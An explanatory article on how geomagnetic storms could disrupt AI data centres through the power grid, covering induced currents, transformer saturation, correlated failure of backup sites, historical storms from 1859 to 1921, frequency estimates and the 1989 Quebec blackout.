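# Geomagnetic storms as a correlated failure mode for AI-dependent infrastructure

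## How a solar eruption can interrupt an AI service

A geomagnetic storm is a disturbance of the Earth's magnetic field that begins when material from the Sun strikes the field and lasts hours to days. Storms push electric currents through long conductors that connect to the ground. In September 1859, the strongest storm on record drove currents through telegraph wires, shocking operators and starting fires. In March 1989, a storm drove currents through Quebec's high-voltage lines, and about six million people lost power for nine hours. AI services run on specialised chips in data centres that depend on the same kind of lines, so a storm could take a service offline without damaging the chips.

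### From the Sun to the ground

The largest geomagnetic storms begin with a coronal mass ejection (CME), a cloud of magnetised plasma that the Sun throws into space. A CME heading for Earth usually takes a day or more to arrive, though the U.S. Department of Energy's *Geomagnetic Disturbance Monitoring Approach and Implementation Strategies* (2019) puts the fastest at about 14 hours. The strength of the storm depends largely on the direction of the magnetic field inside the cloud. A field that points south, opposite to the Earth's own field on the side facing the Sun, joins with the Earth's field and lets far more energy into the space around the planet than one that points north.

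That energy drives electric currents high overhead. The auroral electrojet, a band of current about 100 km up, matters most to power grids. NERC's *Computing Geomagnetically-Induced Current in the Bulk-Power System* (2013), a guide from the body that sets reliability rules for North American grids, attributes the largest storm-induced currents in power systems to the electrojet. The electrojet normally stays at high latitudes, but in a severe storm it spreads towards the equator, over grids that are rarely exposed to it.

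As the electrojet strengthens and shifts, the magnetic field beneath it changes. By Faraday's law, this change induces an electric field at the Earth's surface, called the geoelectric field. Even in a fairly strong storm this field is only several volts per kilometre, too weak for a person to notice, but the voltage adds up along the whole length of a power line.

The strength of the electric field depends heavily on the rock. A magnetic disturbance induces currents in the ground, which cancel the disturbance further down. The total current is about the same whatever the rock, so more resistive rock needs a stronger electric field to carry it. In uniform ground, the field grows with the square root of the resistivity, so rock a hundred times more resistive gives a field ten times as strong. The topsoil hardly matters, because slow magnetic variations reach far below it. For a variation with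 a period of 1,000 seconds, NERC's formula gives a depth of about 500 km in poorly conducting rock (0.001 siemens per metre) and about 50 km in rock that conducts a hundred times better.

The electric field that a storm produces in the ground can differ enormously between neighbouring places. *Mapping a Carrington storm* (Love, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) combined magnetic records of 40 storms with electrical surveys of the ground at 1,616 sites to estimate what a repeat of the 1859 storm would do to the United States. Within Virginia alone, the modelled peak fields range from about 0.05 to 30 V/km, a factor of 600. The upper figure is uncertain (its 68% confidence interval is 19 to 47 V/km), but records of the 1989 storm support the pattern. *Magnetic storms and geoelectric hazards* (Love, Bedrosian and colleagues, 2026) mapped that storm and found that American power systems had suffered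 interference where the ground gives a strong electric field for a given magnetic disturbance.

The strength of the electric field also depends on latitude. NERC's *Project 2013-03 Geomagnetic Disturbance Mitigation* (2014) starts from 8 V/km, a cautious estimate of the once-in-a-century field at 60 degrees of geomagnetic latitude (latitude relative to the magnetic poles) over resistive Quebec rock. Planners multiply this by a latitude factor and a rock factor. The latitude factor is 1 at 60 degrees, about 0.3 at 50 degrees (New York) and 0.1 at 40 degrees (New Orleans). A utility at 55 degrees, with a latitude factor of 0.562 and a rock factor of 0.81, would plan for 8 × 0.562 × 0.81, or about 3.6 V/km.

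The 8 V/km figure and the 30 V/km figure for Virginia describe different things. The first is an average over a wide area, and the same NERC material allows for local peaks of 20 V/km. The second is for the worst single place, in a storm bigger than any since 1859. A long line crosses areas of strong and weak electric field and responds to something like their average.

### How the current gets into the grid

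The voltage that a storm induces along a power line drives a current only if the line is part of a closed circuit. A grounded transformer at each end completes that circuit through the earth. The three phase windings of a large transformer often meet at a common point, the neutral, which engineers connect solidly to the earth so that a fault on one phase trips the protection quickly and does not raise the voltage on the other two. During a storm, geomagnetically induced current (GIC) comes up from the earth through one neutral, divides among the three phase wires and returns to earth through the neutral at the far end. Windings without a connection to earth carry no GIC.

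GIC changes direction over seconds to hours, while the grid's own current alternates 50 or 60 times a second. For the grid it is practically direct current, which makes the basic calculation short:

- voltage = geoelectric field × line length
- current = voltage ÷ resistance of the loop

In this example, a 150 km line lies along the field and has a loop resistance of 3 ohms for the three phases together, including the transformers and their ground connections. At 2 V/km, roughly the field that NERC cites for Quebec in 1989, the voltage is 2 × 150 = 300 V, which drives 300 / 3 = 100 A through the neutral, or about 33 A per phase. At 8 V/km, the same line has 1,200 V and 400 A in the neutral, or about 133 A per phase, well above the 75 A per phase at which NERC's rules require a study of the transformer's heating.

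Three ohms may be slightly high. In the small example network in NERC's guide, a 160 km line has a loop resistance of about 2.3 ohms. Scaling the guide's results to 2 V/km gives about 152 A through the transformer at the end of that line, or 51 A per phase. The current also depends heavily on the field's direction. At 10 V/km, an eastward field drives 762 A through this transformer, and a northward one only 127 A. The field keeps turning during a storm, so a line's orientation doesn't protect it for long.

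Longer lines collect more voltage but also have more resistance, so the current rises less with each added kilometre. With the resistances in NERC's example, a field of 2 V/km would drive about 84 A through a 50 km line, 139 A through a 150 km line and 166 A through a 300 km line, and the current could not exceed 206 A at any length. Lower resistance per kilometre raises that limit, and the lines that carry the most power have thick, bundled conductors to keep their resistance low. The U.S. Department of Energy therefore worries most about transformers at 230 kV and above, and about those at the geographical edge of a network, where long lines end.

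Engineers usually state the severity for a given transformer as an effective current per phase. *A State-Level Assessment of Space Weather Impact on the Virginia Power Grid* (2026) explains that this measure counts the current in all the windings, whereas a reading at the neutral alone can be misleading.

### What the current does to a transformer

A transformer passes power from one winding to another through an iron core, whose magnetic flux swings back and forth with each cycle of the grid. The core can carry only a limited amount of flux, and designers save iron by letting the peak of each swing come fairly close to that limit. Geomagnetically induced current (GIC) adds a constant push in one direction, so swings in that direction now reach the limit. For part of one half of every cycle, the core can take no more flux, and the winding draws a large pulse of extra current from the grid.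 This half-cycle saturation develops over seconds to minutes and has three effects.

The first effect is heating, because magnetic flux that no longer fits in the transformer's core strays into the windings, clamps and tank walls. According to NERC's 2014 material, hot spots do most of their warming in 2 to 20 minutes, so a short spike of GIC may pass before the metal gets hot, while a lower current that persists can do more harm. The transformer's age, condition and design also make a large difference.

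Saturation also raises the demand for reactive power, the power that flows back and forth to sustain magnetic and electric fields. The extra current pulse lags behind the voltage, so it acts as a sudden new reactive load. When the grid cannot meet that load nearby, its voltage sags. One saturated transformer would be a minor problem, but a storm can saturate dozens or hundreds within the same few minutes.

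The third effect is harmonics, which are currents at multiples of the grid frequency. The pulses contain them because they are sharp and lopsided, unlike the smooth wave that grid equipment is designed for. Harmonics spread through the network and can make protective relays disconnect healthy equipment. Some of that equipment supplies reactive power, so the storm can raise demand for it and cut its supply at the same time. The Space Weather Advisory Group's *Results of the First National Survey of User Needs for Space Weather* (2024), by a panel that advises the US government, attributes the Quebec blackout of 1989 to this combination. Operators may have no time to intervene before the voltage collapses.

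The length of an outage depends heavily on whether the storm collapses the grid or overheats its transformers. A collapse that damages little equipment can end within hours or days, and lines and transformers that disconnect early may escape harm. A large transformer that has overheated has to be replaced, and the wait for some of these is more than 18 months, according to the Department of Energy.

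### From the grid to the user

The GIC stays in the high-voltage network and does not reach the servers, because direct current cannot pass by induction from one transformer winding to another. The storm affects the data centre through low or distorted voltage, or a loss of supply. If the supply fails, the site switches to batteries and then to backup generators. It may also switch to them during a brief voltage dip, while the grid is still running.

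When someone types a question into an AI service, the request travels over a network to a data centre, perhaps on another continent, and the answer travels back. The service needs at least six things for this to work.

| Need | What it is for | How a storm could interrupt it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power | Runs the chips, and most of what follows | Voltage collapse, or a dip that sends the site to its backup |
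| Cooling | Removes the heat of the chips, which would otherwise shut down within minutes | Pumps and chillers stop, or the water supply does |
| Network | Carries requests and answers | Equipment along the route loses power |
| Timing signals | Keep the clocks of many machines in step | A disturbed upper atmosphere degrades satellite signals |
| Staff | Switch systems over and make repairs | Transport and telephones fail in the blackout |
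| Fuel | Keeps generators running after the first tanks are empty | Deliveries stop, or other users come first |

The evidence behind these rows is uneven. A geomagnetic storm caused a power failure in 1989. During the storm of May 2024, according to the Space Weather Advisory Group, satellite receivers made larger errors in time and position and in extreme cases lost the signal. Many data centres can keep time on local clocks during such a gap, so timing is probably the least urgent of the six. The rows for cooling, staff and fuel, and most of the row for the network, are inferred from the effects of any long, widespread blackout. The storm would have little direct effect on these four, but they also depend on the grid, so they would tend to fail in the same region in the same days.

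### What the storm indices leave out

Forecasters grade storms with a few standard numbers. None was designed for grid operators, and they are easy to overinterpret.

Dst, an hourly average from a handful of stations, estimates in nanotesla how far the magnetic field near the equator has dropped. Values below about −50 count as a storm, and the March 1989 storm reached −589. Dst is good for ranking storms by overall size, but it mostly reflects a ring of current circling the Earth far out in space, and hourly averaging hides the fast changes that induce electric fields. An operator at 55 degrees north cannot tell from Dst whether the electrojet is overhead.

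The Kp index rates how disturbed Earth's magnetic field was over a three-hour window on a scale from 0 to 9, using observatories at middle latitudes around the world. The scale stops at 9, however violent the storm. In *Is Kp=9o a useful classification of extreme geomagnetic storms*, Kelly and Thomson compared such indices with the rate of change of the magnetic field, a common stand-in for geomagnetically induced currents. Only 8 of 24 observatories recorded their fastest change while Kp was at its maximum. The local index, K, which each observatory calculates for itself, was also a poor guide to the rate of change. At Eskdalemuir in Scotland, the peak rate during periods of K = 9 ranged from 58 to 1,262 nanotesla per minute.

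The G-scale, which the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) uses in its public warnings, has the same problem because it relabels Kp values, with G1 corresponding to a Kp of 5 and G5 to a Kp of 9. G5 storms occur about every 33 months on average. The US Department of Energy considers only the very largest of them a concern for utilities, so "G5" covers both storms that barely affect grids and a repeat of the 1859 storm.

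Grid operators want to know the current strength and direction of the electric field over their own lines, measured in volts per kilometre. A model that NOAA built with the US Geological Survey maps both across the United States every minute. Its accuracy depends on magnetic stations on the ground, which are so sparse in North America that many grid planners work with estimates. Some operators measure the ground current in their systems directly. PJM's *Geomagnetic Disturbances* describes how PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, monitors detectors at its members' sites and operates more cautiously if the ground current persists.

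### Common cause and spreading failure

A correlated failure is one in which several systems fail together. There are two routes to it, and they call for different defences.

In a common-cause failure, one event hits many systems separately. In the Texas blackout of February 2021, cold weather froze generating units across the state within about a day, and more than 4.5 million people lost power. The cold reached all the units, so the failure did not have to spread from one to another. Geomagnetically induced currents (GIC) work the same way. Grid planners normally test whether the system survives the loss of one or two components, but under NERC's rules for storms they instead treat GIC as a stress on the whole network at once.

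In a spreading failure, one breakdown causes the next. If an operator switches off an overheating transformer to save it, the voltage along the lines remains and drives current to earth by other paths. According to the Department of Energy, this typically raises the GIC in neighbouring transformers, which may then overheat too. *Major Space Weather Risks Identified via Coupled Physics-Engineering-Economic Modeling* (2024) warns more generally that automatic disconnections meant to prevent damage can destabilise a grid and make it harder to restart.

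A storm can do both: it weakens everything at once, and then single failures spread more easily through what remains.

A geomagnetic storm can disrupt several data centres at once, so the usual calculation for backups, which assumes that sites fail independently, can be badly wrong. Suppose an AI company runs its service from two data centres, and each has a 1% chance of being down on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that both are down on the same day is one in 10,000. With a third such site, the chance that all three are down is one in a million.

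If a shared cause, such as a regional blackout, also takes down every site on 0.1% of days, two sites are down together on about 0.11% of days, eleven times as often as without it. Adding a third site lowers the figure only to about 0.10%, because similar backups can't prevent outages from the shared cause. Backup generators can keep sites running for a while, since a generator cut off from the grid has no long line to collect GIC. But if every site in the region depends on the same fuel depots, the sites again share a cause of failure when their tanks run low.

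A hospital or bank that pays for two AI services has a real fallback only if they run in data centres on different stretches of grid, and customers often do not know where their services run. A useful backup during a geomagnetic storm is on another grid, preferably at a lower magnetic latitude and over more conductive rock, or needs no data centre at all.

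## The storms of 1859 and 1921: how large and how frequent

The right amount to spend on protecting a grid or data centre from geomagnetic storms depends on how strong they get and how often they occur. Most of the evidence about the strongest storms comes from those of September 1859 and May 1921. There were few observatories and some instruments went off the scale, so physicists have reconstructed both storms from partial records. Their estimates of the 1859 storm's strength differ by a factor of two.

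### September 1859

On 1 September 1859, the English astronomers Richard Carrington and Richard Hodgson independently saw a bright flare on the Sun. Magnetic observatories recorded the start of a storm 17.6 hours later. People saw aurora overhead at magnetic latitudes as low as 25 degrees, and telegraphs failed or worked erratically around the world. On the line between Boston and Portland, Maine, two operators disconnected their batteries and exchanged messages for about two hours using only the current the storm drove through the wire.

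Automatic magnetometers at some observatories could not record the large, fast changes in the magnetic field during the 1859 storm. The most useful record comes from the Colaba observatory in Bombay, where staff read the instrument by eye, hourly in calm conditions and as often as every five minutes during the storm.

Today's Dst index is the mean disturbance at four low-latitude observatories, in South Africa, Japan, Hawaii and Puerto Rico. Researchers calculate each station's disturbance by averaging its horizontal magnetic field over an hour, subtracting the normal quiet value and adjusting for latitude. For 1859 they have only Colaba's record, so they must estimate how one station relates to the global mean. The storm peaked at Colaba around midday, which helps because the disturbance near noon is usually close to the global average, while it is larger at dusk and smaller at dawn.

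In *The extreme magnetic storm of 1–2 September 1859*, Tsurutani and colleagues (2003) gave the highest estimate of the storm's Dst, about −1,760 nT. They inferred it from the probable magnetic strength of the CME and found it consistent with a drop of about 1,600 nT recorded at Colaba. But the Colaba figure was a single reading and Dst is an hourly average, so it isn't directly comparable with the −589 nT of March 1989.

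*On the uncertain intensity estimate of the 1859 Carrington storm* (Love et al., 2024) recalculates the storm's intensity from a fuller version of the Colaba data. The nine readings from the peak hour average 1,004 nT, or 902 nT without the most extreme one, 1,821 nT at 06:20 universal time. In large modern storms, Dst was about 96% of the peak hourly value at a single station near local noon, with a scatter of about 12%. This ratio gives a Dst for the Carrington storm of −964 nT (68% interval −855 to −1,087) with the extreme reading and −866 nT (−768 to −977) without it.

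There is good reason to doubt the extreme reading. By the same kind of statistics, fewer than one in a million storms of that size would produce it. Staff took it just after an unexplained gap in the series and may have been struggling with the instrument. Alternatively, the reading may be correct, and other electric currents above the day side of the Earth may have briefly added to the effect of the ring current. Both explanations favour the lower figure.

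The magnetic field's rate of change, which matters more to a grid than Dst, was also extreme in 1859. Magnetic traces from Kew and Greenwich suggest that the field over London changed by more than 700 nT per minute. The once-in-a-century rate there, estimated from digital-era records, is 350 to 400 nT per minute.

### May 1921

Newspapers and engineering journals covered the storm of May 1921, so its effects are easier to trace hour by hour. Love, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of the May 1921 Superstorm on American Telecommunication Systems*, attribute it to four CMEs. The third set off the main storm at 17:12 Eastern time on 14 May. Dst reached its lowest point between midnight and 01:00, at about the time people in San Juan, Puerto Rico, saw aurora directly overhead. Most of the trouble on North American telegraph and telephone lines came in the six hours or so between the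 start of the main storm and the Dst minimum.

Researchers found 38 specific cases of damage to telegraph and telephone equipment during the 1921 storm, including melted fuses, burned coils and seven fires. One fire destroyed the railway station at Brewster, New York, and another badly damaged telephone lines at the station in Albany. The best-known fire, in Manhattan, gave the event its popular name, the New York Railroad Storm, but may have been unrelated to the storm. It broke out when the magnetic disturbance was below its peak, and the railway's head of electrical equipment was unsure of the cause.

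Space Weather Archive's *The Great Geomagnetic Storm of May 1921* (2020) reports voltages of up to 1,000 V on some American telegraph lines, which a field of 5 V/km would produce along 200 km of wire. Some engineers got their lines working again by disconnecting them from the ground. Grid operators can't easily do the same because their fault protection needs the ground connection. The grid was small in 1921, but a newspaper in New Ulm, Minnesota, reported damage to a power system. Historians had usually given March 1940 as the first such case.

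*Intensity and impact of the New York Railroad superstorm of May 1921* (Love, Hayakawa and Cliver, 2019) puts the 1921 storm at −907 ± 132 nT, so it may have been as strong as the Carrington storm of 1859. A storm in February 1872 was of roughly the same class. *The Extreme Space Weather Event of 1872 February* (2025) gives it a conservative −834 nT and lists 13 places within 20 degrees of the magnetic equator that reported aurora, compared with one each for 1859 and 1921. The three storms occurred within 62 years, and no storm of their class has occurred in the 105 years since 1921.

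### What a repeat would induce in the ground

The 1921 storm did most of its damage in the American Midwest and East, where the rock is resistive, and the interference in the 1989 storm followed the same pattern. The location of the damage is fairly predictable because the rock doesn't change between storms.

The map of a Carrington-scale storm by Love and colleagues, which includes the extreme Virginia values, shows peak fields above 5 V/km at many places in those two regions. On average the fields are about 55% stronger than in March 1989. Modelled voltages differed from those measured on 30 long lines by about 18%, which is a small error for this subject. The extrapolation is a bigger worry, because none of the storms used to make the map was as strong as the one it depicts.

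### The cloud that missed in July 2012

On 23 July 2012, the Sun ejected a very fast CME that missed Earth. If the same region had erupted about nine days earlier, it would have been facing Earth. Recent work suggests the event was smaller than its common description as a Carrington-class near miss implies.

A storm's strength depends heavily on the electric field carried by the solar wind, the stream of plasma from the Sun. This field is strong when the wind is fast and the wind's magnetic field points south. Love, Rigler and colleagues (2026) related the electric field to Dst over six solar cycles in *Interplanetary electric fields for extreme magnetic storms*. They estimate that a direct hit from the 2012 cloud, which carried a field of 69.6 millivolts per metre (mV/m), would most likely have produced a Dst of about −495 nT, with a range of −378 to −648 nT. That would have been a severe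 storm, but probably a little weaker than the one in 1989.

Their other figures seem inconsistent with this one, because the stronger field in 2012 goes with a weaker storm. A storm like March 1989, at −594 nT in the version of the index they use, goes with a field of only 54 mV/m, and a Carrington-class storm with 95 mV/m. The difference probably arises because the relationship between field and storm is noisy, and estimating the storm from the field is not the same as estimating the field from the storm. When either one is extreme, the other is typically less extreme. This is regression to the mean, which is also central to a dispute about whether storms have an upper limit.

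### Is there a ceiling?

In July 2026, NASA announced that there may be no limit to how strongly the Earth responds to solar storms, and headlines followed about worst cases having been understated. The announcement was based on *Regression to the Mean can Explain Saturation of Geomagnetic Storms* (Sivadas, Sibeck and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature.

Sivadas and colleagues argue that the apparent levelling off, or saturation, of the Earth's response to very strong solar wind is an artefact. Measurements had seemed to show this saturation for decades, and theorists had ten explanations for it and no consensus. Spacecraft measure the solar wind about 1.5 million km upstream, and it changes unpredictably on the way, so a reading differs from what reaches the Earth by at least 30%. Because true extremes are rare, an extreme reading is more likely to be too high than too low. The Earth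 responds to the weaker wind that actually arrives, so its response plotted against the upstream reading flattens, even if the response to the real wind is linear.

The team used spacecraft closer to the Earth to estimate the size of the errors, then corrected for them. The corrected response was linear up to 15 mV/m. Beyond that they had too little data to judge its shape, so the claim that storms could have twice the expected impact comes from extending the line to about 25 mV/m.

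The statistical argument looks strong, but it doesn't settle what happens in the largest storms. In the *Peer Review File* (2026) that accompanies the paper, one referee agreed that the effect can produce about the observed amount of apparent saturation, but cautioned that this does not prove all saturation is apparent. Sarah Vines, a space scientist quoted in Physics Today's *Geomagnetic storms could get worse than we thought* (2026), said the physical models of saturation may still contain relevant physics.

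The data also stop far short of a Carrington storm. Love and colleagues associate one with 95 mV/m, about six times the highest level in the corrected data, though their measure of the electric field is slightly different. In their own study, published in the same month, they reject a straight line for Dst with confidence. The two results don't flatly contradict each other, because Sivadas and colleagues mainly used an index of activity near the poles, whereas Dst mostly reflects the ring current. Noise in solar wind readings could also account for some of the bend that Love and colleagues found.

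The paper raises the concern that simulations starting from a hypothetical solar wind may underestimate the resulting storm. It matters much less for estimates of how often a storm of, say, −850 nT occurs, because those start from ground measurements, which already include the Earth's response.

### How often

A return period is an average, and storms don't keep to a schedule. If they arrive independently at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in the next ten years is

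p = 1 − exp(−10/T)

where T is the return period in years. A 100-year storm has a 9.5% chance per decade. A 250-year storm, the kind that the 2026 loss models assume, has a 3.9% chance. The real rate rises and falls with the 11-year solar cycle, but over a whole decade this mostly averages out.

T is hard to estimate because the standard Dst series begins in 1957 and its strongest storm, in 1989, fell short of −850 nT. Estimating the frequency of a −850 nT storm therefore requires extending a curve past the data, usually a power law or a lognormal. In a power law, each doubling of storm size divides the frequency by the same factor. That factor grows with each doubling in a lognormal, where the logarithm of storm size follows a bell curve, so giant storms are rarer.

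Suppose that storms deeper than 125 nT come twice a year, and storms deeper than 250 nT once in three years. These are made-up round numbers. A power law through both points, and one of the many lognormals that also fit them, continue like this:

| Storm deeper than | Power law | Lognormal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 250 nT | every 3 years | every 3 years |
| 500 nT | every 18 years | every 28 years |
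| 1,000 nT | every 108 years | every 420 years |

Sixty years of data would contain about three storms deeper than 500 nT under the power law and about two under the lognormal, a difference too small to tell the two distributions apart reliably. But the chance per decade of a storm reaching 1,000 nT is 8.8% under the power law and 2.4% under the lognormal.

Published estimates depend on which curve is fitted to the storm record. Riley (2012), in *On the probability of occurrence of extreme space weather events*, used a power law and estimated a probability of about 12% per decade for a storm reaching −850 nT. Riley and Love (2017), in *Extreme geomagnetic storms*, estimated 10.3% with a power law and 3.0% with a lognormal.

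Which storms researchers include, and how they fit the curve, can affect the estimate as much as the type of curve. Love, Rigler and colleagues (2015), in *On the lognormality of historical magnetic-storm intensity statistics*, found that a lognormal fits the storms of 1957 to 2012 better than a power law does. Their lognormal still gave 1.13 storms of −850 nT or stronger per century (95% interval 0.42 to 2.41), or about an 11% chance per decade, which is close to Riley's power-law figure.

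Other methods mostly give lower probabilities. *Extreme-event magnetic storm probabilities derived from rank statistics of historical Dst intensities* (Love, 2021) covers storms back to 1902, including the 1921 storm. Love and colleagues (2024) extended those results with an extreme-value distribution, a family of curves designed for the largest events in a record, and estimated return periods of 445 years for a storm of −866 nT and 1,003 years for one of −964 nT. *Probability estimation of a Carrington-like geomagnetic storm* (Moriña, Serra and colleagues, 2019) models the waiting times between storms, with the typical wait growing exponentially with storm size. David Roodman, who reviewed the risk for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, also used extreme-value methods and arrived at a probability far below Riley's. *Using the aa index over the last 14 solar cycles*, which relies on an index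 that goes back to 1868, gives an intermediate estimate.

| Estimate | Storm size (nT) | Return period (years) | Chance per decade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Riley | −850 | 78 | 12% |
| Love and colleagues, 2015 | −850 | 88 | 11% |
| Riley and Love, power law | −850 | 92 | 10.3% |
| *Using the aa index* | −809 | 151 | 6.4% |
| Riley and Love, lognormal | −850 | 328 | 3.0% |
| Love and colleagues, 2024 | −866 | 445 | 2.2% |
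| Love and colleagues, 2024 | −964 | 1,003 | 1.0% |
| Moriña and colleagues | Carrington-size | 530 to 2,200 | 0.46% to 1.88% |

The historical record is plausible under both rates, so it can't settle which is right. At Riley's rate, there would be about a 26% chance of the 105 years since 1921 passing without another such storm. At one storm per 445 years, there would be about a 31% chance of at least one more storm in the 167 years since 1859, as happened in 1921. A few per cent per decade seems a sensible working figure for a storm like those of 1859 and 1921, though 1% and 10% are both defensible.

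In December 2025 Jeffrey Love, the lead researcher on many of these papers, told the US Geological Survey's news service (USGS, 2025) that these large storms are "100-year-type events". That description fits the 2015 estimate much better than the 2024 one.

Love and colleagues point out that if the Carrington storm was weaker than people think, the danger today is greater. Its effects on the telegraphs are known, and weaker storms happen more often, so storms capable of those effects would be more common.

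Smaller storms are much easier to count. Storms comparable to the one that blacked out Quebec in March 1989 occur roughly once every four solar cycles, according to the 2026 review by Love and colleagues. That is about once every 43 years, or about a one-in-five chance per decade.

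## The Quebec blackout of March 1989

The storm of March 1989 was weaker than those of 1859 and 1921, but it is the only geomagnetic storm to have caused a large-scale grid collapse in North America. Early on 13 March it shut down the grid of Hydro-Québec, Quebec's electric utility, in about 90 seconds. About six million people lost power, and restoring most of the supply took nine hours. The blackout is the main example of a storm causing voltage collapse with little lasting damage to equipment.

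### Ninety seconds

Quebec's largest power stations were far from its cities. Two corridors of 735 kV lines, each about 1,000 km long, ran south to Montreal and Quebec City, one from the La Grande hydroelectric complex near James Bay and the other from Churchill Falls in Labrador. At 2:44 a.m. the system was generating about 21,500 MW, of which La Grande supplied 9,500 MW.

Long, heavily loaded lines use a lot of reactive power. Seven static compensators on the James Bay corridor supplied it and held the voltage steady. Each is a set of capacitors and coils with fast electronic switches, and can add or absorb reactive power within a fraction of a second.

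*A 21st Century View of the March 1989 Magnetic Storm* (Boteler, 2019) attributes the storm to two CMEs. Boteler's slides for the US National Academies give their arrival times as 8:27 p.m. Quebec time on 12 March and 2:43 a.m. on 13 March. Hydro-Québec's operators had been correcting voltage swings since the evening. The second CME caused a sudden surge in the auroral electrojet, which by then lay over Quebec, and the first compensator tripped (disconnected automatically) about a minute later.

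*Electric Utility Industry Experience with Geomagnetic Disturbances* (Barnes, Rizy and colleagues, 1991) gives the times of the trips. *Space Weather Effects on Power Transmission Systems* (Béland and Small) gives the intervals for the last two steps.

| Time (a.m.) | Seconds after first trip | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2:44:17 | 0 | A compensator at Chibougamau trips |
| 2:44:19 | 2 | The other Chibougamau compensator trips |
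| 2:44:33 to 2:44:46 | 16 to 29 | Four compensators at Albanel and Némiscau trip |
| 2:45:16 | 59 | The last compensator, at La Vérendrye, trips |
| 2:45:25 | 68 | Five 735 kV lines trip within 0.3 seconds, cutting off La Grande |
| about 2:45:31 | 74 | Churchill Falls separates from the grid |
| by about 2:45:50 | about 93 | The whole network is down |

*Geomagnetic Storms and Long-Term Impacts on Power Systems* (Kirkham, Makarov and colleagues, 2011) puts the blackout slightly earlier, at 2:45:32. Either way, the operators had no realistic chance to intervene.

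The five lines probably disconnected because their relays responded to an unstable grid as they would to a short circuit. Hydro-Québec protected its 735 kV lines with distance relays, which divide voltage by current. Voltage drops and current rises during a short circuit, and also when a grid's generators fall out of step with one another.

The loss of La Grande removed about 9,450 MW of generation, equal to 44% of the load. When generation falls short, the remaining generators slow down and the grid's frequency drops. Automatic relays in Montreal and Quebec City began disconnecting customers to restore the balance, but they cut too little load too slowly. Power swings then separated Churchill Falls from the grid, and the rest of the system collapsed.

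Estimates of the electric field that caused the blackout differ by about a factor of ten. Barnes and colleagues calculated about 10 V/km from magnetic records in Ottawa, assuming that the disturbance near Chibougamau was similar and that the ground was uniformly resistive. They also describe a Hydro-Québec simulation that reproduced the harmonic distortion on the grid with only 1.0 to 1.2 V/km. At 1 V/km, about 700 A of GIC circulated in the simulated James Bay network. The simulation seems the better guide to the average field along the lines, because Hydro-Québec could compare its results with what happened on the grid. If so, a fairly modest field was enough to cause the blackout.

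### Why healthy equipment disconnected

Half-cycle saturation in Hydro-Québec's transformers produced harmonics throughout the network, and these tripped the compensators. In an example from Walling and Taylor's *High-Level Harmonic Distortion During Geomagnetic Disturbances*, a GIC equal to 6.8% of a transformer's rated current makes it draw reactive current equal to 13% of the rating and harmonic current equal to 16.7%.

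Capacitors attract these harmonics, because the current through a capacitor is proportional to frequency as well as voltage. Suppose a capacitor bank is carrying its normal current, and the supply acquires a second and a fourth harmonic, each at 10% of the normal voltage. The second harmonic adds a current of 20% and the fourth a current of 40%. The currents combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

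√(1² + 0.2² + 0.4²) ≈ 1.095

The total is 9.5% above normal. One of Hydro-Québec's overload relays had a limit only 8% above its reference current.

Relays tripped on excess current at Chibougamau and on excess voltage at La Vérendrye. At Albanel and Némiscau, the relays that tripped were protecting third-harmonic filters, which were receiving a distorted supply they were not built to handle.

Engineers had designed these relays for ordinary faults, which are usually local. If one compensator develops a fault, disconnecting it saves an expensive machine, and the others make up for the loss. In a geomagnetic storm, the same distortion reaches all the compensators at once, so relays with similar settings can disconnect them all within a minute.

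Whether the relays malfunctioned depends on whether they were meant to protect individual machines or the whole grid. Kirkham and colleagues say that the protection mostly did its job, because GIC damaged no equipment directly as far as they could establish. But Hydro-Québec later found that the compensators could have tolerated the storm, and that none would have tripped if the limits had been higher. The cautious settings meant to protect each machine endangered the whole grid. Data centres create a similar conflict when they disconnect themselves to protect their servers.

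Harmonics also tripped equipment outside Quebec. A static compensator at Fargo, North Dakota, disconnected at about 2:46 a.m. Quebec time and returned to service nine minutes later. Allegheny Power, a utility in the eastern United States, had trips at 10 of its 24 large capacitor installations during the storm. These grids stayed up, which Barnes and colleagues attribute partly to light loads that left most systems enough reactive power to cope.

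In November 2001, a weaker storm tripped a compensator in Christchurch, New Zealand. The operators first suspected the direct-current link between the country's two main islands. According to Béland and Small, they took another 15 to 20 minutes to suspect a geomagnetic storm, which they confirmed by finding a warning on a NOAA website. New Zealand's grid company had considered its risk low because its lines are fairly short and the country lies at middle latitudes.

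Planners could miss this danger if they study only reactive power. Walling and Taylor modelled a small grid in an electric field of 6.2 V/km. The ordinary 60 Hz voltage stayed above 95% of normal everywhere, which would look safe in a standard study. But harmonic currents in the generator were more than 2.5 times the limit for continuous operation, and most of the second harmonic came from a transformer 320 km away. Walling and Taylor chose a grid that tends to amplify harmonics, so these numbers are not typical.

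### How the voltage collapsed

Voltage collapse is self-reinforcing. The most power a line can carry is roughly V²/X, where V is the voltage at its ends and X is its reactance, or opposition to alternating current. A 10% fall in voltage cuts both this limit and the reactive power from a simple capacitor by 19%. Many customers' machines also draw more current to make up for the lower voltage, and the extra current uses up more reactive power in the lines.

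Transformers near cities can make this worse because many have tap changers, which adjust the ratio between the windings to keep customers' voltage normal. When the transmission voltage sags, the tap changers restore customers' demand, which strains the grid further. Gérin-Lajoie, an engineer at Hydro-Québec, points to studies suggesting that the reactive demand from saturated transformers, together with tap changers, could have caused a voltage collapse in 1989. The false trips were the immediate cause of the blackout, but it might have happened without them.

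Most of the damage occurred after the grid broke apart. A long high-voltage line with little load behaves like a large capacitor and raises the voltage, so the sudden loss of customers and compensators produced overvoltages. These damaged two transformers at the La Grande 4 power station, a compensator's transformer at Chibougamau, several surge arresters, and a coil at Némiscau that normally helps hold the voltage down. The Némiscau coil needed factory repairs, according to Hutchins (2024). The storm also damaged a transformer at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, apparently by overheating it.

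NERC's *Effects of Geomagnetic Disturbances on the Bulk Power System* (2012) expects recovery from a voltage collapse like Quebec's to take hours to days.

### Restarting a grid from nothing

Power stations need electricity to run their pumps, controls and generator magnets, so operators can't just switch a grid back on after it has lost all power. They begin with stations that can start from their own batteries or small generators. Hydroelectric stations are good at this because they need little power to start. The operators then energise a line, connect some customers, start more generators and repeat. They have to match supply and demand at each step, or the frequency drifts and the new section trips again. Once several sections are running, they synchronise them and join them together.

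Restarting the grid took most of the day, even though Quebec had plenty of hydroelectric power. Hydro-Québec had restored about 25% of the load after three hours, 48% after five, 65% after seven and 83% after nine.

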